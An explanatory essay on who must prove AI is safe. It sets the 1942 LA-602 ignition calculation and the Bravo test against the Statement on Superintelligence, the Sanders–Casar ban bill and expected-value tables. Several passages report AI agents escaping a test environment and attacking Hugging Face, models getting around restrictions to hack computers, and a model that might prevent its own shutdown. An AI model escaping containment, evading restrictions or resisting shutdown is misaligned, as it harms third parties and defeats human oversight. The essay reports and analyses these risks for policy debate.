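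The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. The fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 as well and produced much more tritium. The designers had left out this reaction even though they were among the best weapons physicists in the world, knew the stakes, and had made no arithmetic errors.

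Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of between two and four. An error of that size in the ratio of gains to losses would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The comparison with LA-602 is somewhat unfair, though, because Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so an omission could easily make their estimate too low. Konopinski and his colleagues were calculating an upper limit and had already assumed far more energy from nitrogen than they expected. An overlooked nitrogen reaction would have had to exceed those assumptions to make their limit too low. Bravo does undermine any confidence that they had thought of every way for air to burn, though they hadn't claimed that.

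### Who has to prove what about AI

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him as saying that it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) reports that experts doubted such a takeover was feasible.

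Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary from later that month, answers Amodei with the example of the physicists of 1942. It argues that they took a frightening hypothesis seriously, "did the physics", and went ahead when the calculations were reassuring. It says that people who warn of catastrophe from AI should show the same discipline, especially since most of the public cannot check what the newest models can do. It adds that people who fear extinction will accept almost any sacrifice to avoid it, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its likelihood.

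The worse an outcome would be, the smaller its probability must be before people can ignore it. A limit of three in a million would be far too strict for a test that could at worst break some windows.

People who want more caution can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Most of Teller's colleagues thought the air wouldn't burn, but they still did the calculation, without asking him for extraordinary evidence that it would. By Compton's account, the bomb's builders had to show that it was safe, and doubt would have counted against the test. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman similarly called any argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe exceedingly weak.

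On this view, AI companies are in a worse position than the physicists because they have no comparable calculation. LA-602 compared two quantities that theorists could at least bound, and its conclusion held at any temperature, so it covered bombs that nobody had designed yet. Nobody knows which two quantities to compare for AI. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as writing that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, says there is no plan yet for making a superintelligence share human aims.

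There is also no single moment at which to do such a calculation for AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a general-purpose capability that the public can then improve. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told a conference in 2025 that controlling AI would take something like a perpetual safety device, with a guarantee for every model that any company ever makes (The Strategist, *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue*, 2025).

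People have no such calculation for AI, only experts' opinions. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Hinton's estimate is at least 30,000 times Compton's supposed threshold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such numbers by comparing them with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and rough expert judgement may be all that is available when doing nothing is itself a choice.

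Ord and colleagues' formula also implies that a near-certain prediction of disaster needs as reliable an argument as a near-certain prediction of safety. The possibility of a flawed argument hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent, because that figure is too large to be outweighed by the risk the formula adds for a flaw. But it does matter for Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom close to 100 percent. If his argument implies 99 percent but has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent if it were flawed, the total is about 72 percent.

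The two lessons conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. People should want strong evidence before they believe that a swarm will take over the internet within a year, but they should also want strong evidence that an experiment won't kill everyone before they run it, even if the danger seems far-fetched.

But in 1942 producing that evidence took only a few theorists, while everyone else carried on building the bomb. If nobody knows how to produce equivalent evidence for AI, a rule requiring developers to do so first would stop them indefinitely. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people would lose by waiting and whether rivals would wait too. The physicists had the same worry about Germany.

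Some claims about AI are narrow enough to investigate now. To test Amodei's claim, researchers could release agents into a closed network of varied computers and count how many others the agents hijack from each computer they have hijacked. If the average stayed above 1, the swarm would keep growing, as a chain reaction does. But OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment in July, so the researchers would first have to show that their experiment was safe.

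## Proposals to ban superintelligence before anyone has built it

Two recent proposals would set the burden of proof for superintelligence before it exists. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, asks governments to forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would forbid it permanently. The proposals differ in what evidence they require and who must provide it, and neither has legal force yet.

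### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is not lifted "before there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted those words in a draft bill that would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres. The draft also quoted a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which they did not do.

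The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 people later added their names. They could sign simply because large companies were trying to build superintelligence, without believing that it was close or even possible.

Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not really a ban, only a demand for adequate safety measures. It would still be a permanent ban in practice if nobody could ever meet its conditions. Scientists can hardly test a superintelligence before it exists, so a consensus would have to rest on theory, or on tests of weaker systems plus an argument that the results carry over, and nobody has a theory of that kind for AI yet.

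The statement also doesn't specify what would count as a consensus. Agreement among nine tenths of the relevant scientists would be broad enough for most scientific questions, but many people would not accept it as proof that a design was safe if the other tenth thought it would kill everyone. Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, so a consensus would have to form despite his objection.

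Public support matters, though it is not evidence about safety, because everyone would bear the risk and people may reasonably refuse a risk that experts consider small. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for this position, so an independent poll with different wording would be better evidence of public opinion.

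### What the Act would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, date the introduction to 3 September. But the release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

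Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it, which is why reports disagree about the definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the announcement, included systems that only matched people and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release issued with the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, drops both. The table compares the two definitions with the one the Future of Life Institute uses.

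| Definition | Level of performance | How widely |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | significantly above all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors, 3 September | equal to or above human | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors, 23 September | above human | most domains |

In both of the sponsors' versions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that could design and release a deadly virus might therefore qualify even if it was poor at most other things.

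Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban developing or deploying a superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules and a process for reviewing models, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, in which a court would dissolve them.

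The pause would cover systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used twice that many to train GPT-4 in 2023, and xAI used fifty times as many for Grok 4. Ten thousand of the graphics processors common in 2024, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would reach the threshold in about a month. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to impose extra duties on developers, without requiring them to pause.

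A limit on computing is easier to apply than a limit on ability, because a developer knows before training starts whether a system will exceed it, and an inspector can check by counting chips. But the limit weakens as engineers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴, and would fall below the limit.

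Landes reports that the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are both in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass. According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new version would have better prospects in committee, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have their own bill.

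### Who would have to produce the evidence

A rule about evidence needs a default for when the evidence is missing or disputed. The existing American arrangement is mostly voluntary. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

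| Rule | Who must show what | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | those who want to build it: that scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | no one builds it |
| The Act's ban | prosecutors: that a system meets the definition | no conviction |
| The Act's pause | the new department: that it has rules and a review process in place | the pause continues |
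| Federal approval after the pause | developers: that a system passes review | no deployment |
| Voluntary sharing, as now | those who want limits: enough to persuade a company or Congress | development continues |

The Act is stricter than the statement in one way, because its ban would remain until Congress changed the law, whatever the evidence about safety. It is weaker in another, because American prosecutors must prove every part of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and experts disagree about whether machines have already reached general intelligence. A company accused of building a superintelligence could call respected witnesses to testify that it had not built one.

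That may be why the sponsors did not rely on the ban alone. The pause depends on a measurable number. The Act also forbids certain warning signs, which have attracted the most criticism.

### Whether the definition already covers existing systems

"Above human performance in most domains" has no fixed meaning until someone decides which humans and which domains. Suppose a model beats the median adult in seven of ten chosen domains but the best expert in only one. It would count as a superintelligence only if the standard is the median adult. The choice of domains matters as much, as it does for any definition of AGI.

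On the widest reading, some current models are at least arguably superintelligent. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, who think machines already have general intelligence, could easily have applied the sponsors' earlier wording, which required only that a system match humans. The sponsors then changed "match or exceed" to "exceed" and "a broad range" to "most", which made that reading harder but did not rule it out. The Future of Life Institute's wording does rule it out, because no current system significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

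Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects instead that the Act covers more than superintelligence itself. It also prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six, and having any one of them is enough. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

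Schlangen then quotes the sponsors' own release for the bill, in which they wrote that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the six. If the sponsors are right, the Act would outlaw the models that leading laboratories have now.

Whether current systems automate AI research depends on what "automate" means. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies speak of recursive self-improvement whenever AI helps to improve a model, while others use the term only for a process without people. John Thickstun of Cornell told CityNews that for years developers have used each generation of models to help write code for the next. If that counts as automation, the Act covers models that nobody has considered dangerous.

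Current systems cannot yet automate AI research, if automation means doing the whole job. The 30 November *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge the results. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also found that AI cannot yet make very significant and fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model.

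A company would find it harder to argue that the words "greatly accelerate" don't cover its work. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Later that week, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A prosecutor could present the company's own filings to a jury as evidence.

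So Schlangen is probably right that at least one laboratory would be breaking the law the day it took effect. That is less embarrassing for the sponsors than he suggests, since they want those laboratories to stop. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement in particular. But a ban on possession reaches well beyond the laboratories. If a freely downloadable model can greatly accelerate AI research, a student with a copy on her computer may possess a forbidden system. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and a student who had read about the precursors might fit that description.

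Better drafting could address much of his objection, which does not concern the definition of superintelligence. Congress could limit the offence to companies above a certain size, or replace "greatly" with a measured rate. But METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that a limit of, say, twice the earlier pace would be hard to enforce.

### The case against a ban

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he added, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He may have meant something different by the word than the bill's sponsors do. In the same speech, he said he had ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

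His administration's main argument, which does not depend on the word, is that advanced AI is part of a strategic competition with China. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones might not, and the world would then face the same danger a little later, from a system the United States had no part in making. The Act would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the American ban would apply even without them. Some supporters of a treaty want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and inspects how their owners use them. Without a similar arrangement, a national ban might only delay superintelligence.

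A ban would also do harm even if it worked. People hope that advanced AI will help cure diseases, and if they are right, patients who could have been treated would die with each year of delay. The extent of the harm depends on what the ban covers. A ban only on machines that outperform everyone at nearly everything would let medical research continue with existing systems and better ones, while a ban on any model that greatly accelerates AI research would stop much more. Someone who believes superintelligence is impossible can accept the narrow ban, since they think nobody could build what it forbids, but has good reason to oppose the wide one.

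Yann LeCun argues that it is too early to make superintelligence safe. In 2024 he compared the attempt to demanding in 1925 that someone make long-distance passenger jets safe, before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers later made jets very safe by building them, studying the crashes and correcting the faults. The comparison works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from. Investigators are still alive after a plane crash, but people who fear superintelligence do not expect anyone to be left to investigate its failure.

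Most AI companies have asked for regulation that falls short of a ban. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a plan that a leading developer published in June. The plan would turn several state laws into a national one and stop the states from adding their own. It would also strengthen the federal office that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. The developer has an obvious interest in a single national rule that lets it continue its work, but the measurements would be useful to anyone who later wanted to write a ban with a numerical threshold.

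Some people in the industry disagree with their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and told the Associated Press that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. They know more about the technology than most legislators, and staff rarely ask for a law that might close their own company. But they chose to come forward, so their statements are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

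### How much evidence should come first

The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready, or when nothing can be done. As a mild example of how quickly a risk can appear, the report notes that cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. It says governments could soften the dilemma by preparing measures that take effect when specific evidence appears, or by requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before a release.

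Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence introduces bias. Companies choose which of their findings to publish, researchers study easily measured harms more than other harms, and a harm that has never occurred leaves no data. Someone who insists on solid evidence will therefore pay most attention to familiar, measurable dangers, whether or not they are the worst. Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's report, which shows that a company can limit what is published even when it lets outsiders in.

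They also point out that industries have delayed regulation by demanding more evidence, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company makes this demand, but not a reason to think that AI is dangerous, since makers of harmless products have also asked for evidence.

Their practical advice distinguishes rules that limit what developers may build from rules that make them report what they are doing. A government needs a strong case to forbid a technology, but a much weaker one to make companies register large models, report accidents and protect employees who reveal problems, because these rules are meant to find out whether a ban is justified. They list 15 measures of this kind.

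Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more favourable to the idea that evidence should guide policy, but recommend much the same steps. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The two groups differ mainly in their concerns. Casper and his colleagues fear that politicians will use missing evidence as an excuse not to act, whereas Bommasani's group wants to prevent rules that have no sound basis. Neither paper gives an argument for banning superintelligence now or for ruling out a ban.

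In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base restrictions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. AI has never caused an extinction, so the risk cannot be estimated from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. There is also no theory for calculating it, whereas astronomers can use the way asteroids move to calculate how often large ones hit the Earth. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has shown skill at judging events so rare and so unlike any others.

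Such forecasting skill would be very hard to show. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.01 percent chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, but not by much. That result had a 37 percent chance by the first forecaster's estimates and a 99 percent chance by the second's, a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, although their estimates for each disaster differ by a factor of 100.

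Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

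Their criticism of the numbers is strong, but it counts against an estimate near zero as much as an estimate of 10 percent, and governments still have to allow the research or forbid it. Their political argument for allowing it rests on the premise that restriction needs justification. A supporter of the statement could answer that the companies also need to justify imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

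Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against expecting better evidence to end the argument in time. It starts with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the student reported it only 10 percent of the time.

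Yudkowsky infers that a fire alarm matters even when people can see the smoke, because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argues that nothing will do this for AI, because each advance will look to many people like one more clever program. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and at first nobody answered. He thought that if experts cannot make such a prediction, they will not recognise when advanced AI is two years away.

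The events of 2026 partly support him. Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) a day after METR's report came out. Other people read the same report, or news of the Riemann proof, and saw an ordinary improvement in software. But legislators, laboratory employees and company executives have publicly called for limits, so fewer people are staying quiet for fear of looking foolish than in 2017.

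His argument is about the value of waiting. It is not evidence that a disaster is likely, because there would be no alarm even if AI were harmless.

### What the numbers would have to be

Some invented numbers show how these arguments bear on a decision. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and a ban that prevented it would cost 5. The ban is worth having if:

probability of disaster × 100 > 5

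The ban is therefore worth having only if the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. At 1 percent the expected loss is 1 unit, so the ban does more harm than good. At 10 percent the expected loss is 10 units and at 50 percent it is 50, so the ban is worth having. Isidor Rabi reasoned this way when he refused to treat Fermi's 10 percent as a remote possibility.

Now suppose that a year's research would show for certain whether the danger was real. If it is real, there is one chance in ten that the year's delay makes it too late to act. At a probability of 10 percent, waiting costs:

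0.10 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 5 = 1.45

The first term is the risk of being too late, and the second is the loss from a ban that people would then impose only if they needed it. They could also remove the risk of being too late by pausing development during that year, at a loss of 0.5 units.

| Chance of disaster | Do nothing | Ban now | Wait a year, then decide | Pause for the year, then decide |
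|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 7.25 | 3.0 |

At 10 percent, an immediate ban is better than never acting, but waiting a year is much better than either. At 50 percent, the ban is better than waiting. If the chance of being too late were one half instead of one tenth, the ban would be slightly better even at 10 percent, where waiting would lose 5.25 units.

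Real research would not give a certain answer. Suppose it looks for a warning sign that appears 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it is not. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises from 1.45 to about 4.1 units, mostly because the sign might fail to appear before a real disaster. If Yudkowsky is right that no informative sign will come, the sign is equally likely in both cases, and nobody learns anything from the year of waiting. People would then have to impose the ban anyway, and the expected loss from waiting would be 5.95 units, more than from banning at once.

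### What the disagreements are about

LeCun and Hinton disagree about the probability. In the example, someone who puts it at 1 percent should choose a different policy from someone who puts it at 50 percent, even if they agree about everything else. Better evidence about AI could bring such estimates closer together.

The size of the loss can matter more than the probability. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 units instead of 100, a ban would be worth having when the probability of disaster was above 0.5 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's estimate was above that figure and the median superforecaster's was below it, so they would disagree about the ban even though both thought extinction unlikely. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent may put the loss so high that almost any probability would justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor object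 to this sensitivity because an error in a number that nobody can check would determine the policy.

The White House's argument about China is mostly about how well a ban would work. The table's figures are for a ban that removes the whole danger. If a ban removed only 40 percent of it because other countries continued development, it would save 4 units at a probability of 10 percent and still lose 5. Someone who shares Sanders's fears could therefore oppose his bill but support a treaty.

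The pause does best at 10 and 50 percent in the table, but only if it does little harm, ends on time and allows research to continue. Opponents doubt that it would meet any of these conditions. The Act's pause has no fixed end, since it lasts until a department that has not yet been created writes its rules. LeCun would add that researchers learn what a new kind of system does by building it, so a pause that prevented the danger would also prevent them from gathering evidence. Supporters can reply that laboratories already have models they barely understand, and that researchers could learn a lot by studying those for a year.

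People also disagree about which mistakes they could undo. Congress could repeal a ban on superintelligence if the fear proved groundless, but the companies would still have lost staff and money, and any patients the technology could have helped would not get back the years they lost. A company could not recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded copies. This is a good argument for being more careful about releases than about laws, but it applies less well to a model that a company keeps on its own computers and could switch off unless the model prevented it.

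Even if everyone agreed on all these numbers, they could still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Schlangen objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The law generally bans products for harm they have done, but there are exceptions. Private citizens may not build nuclear weapons, even if the weapons have hurt no one, and drug companies have to test new medicines before selling them. Sanders and Casar compare the penalty they set to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But Congress wrote those laws after the weapons existed and people knew what they did.
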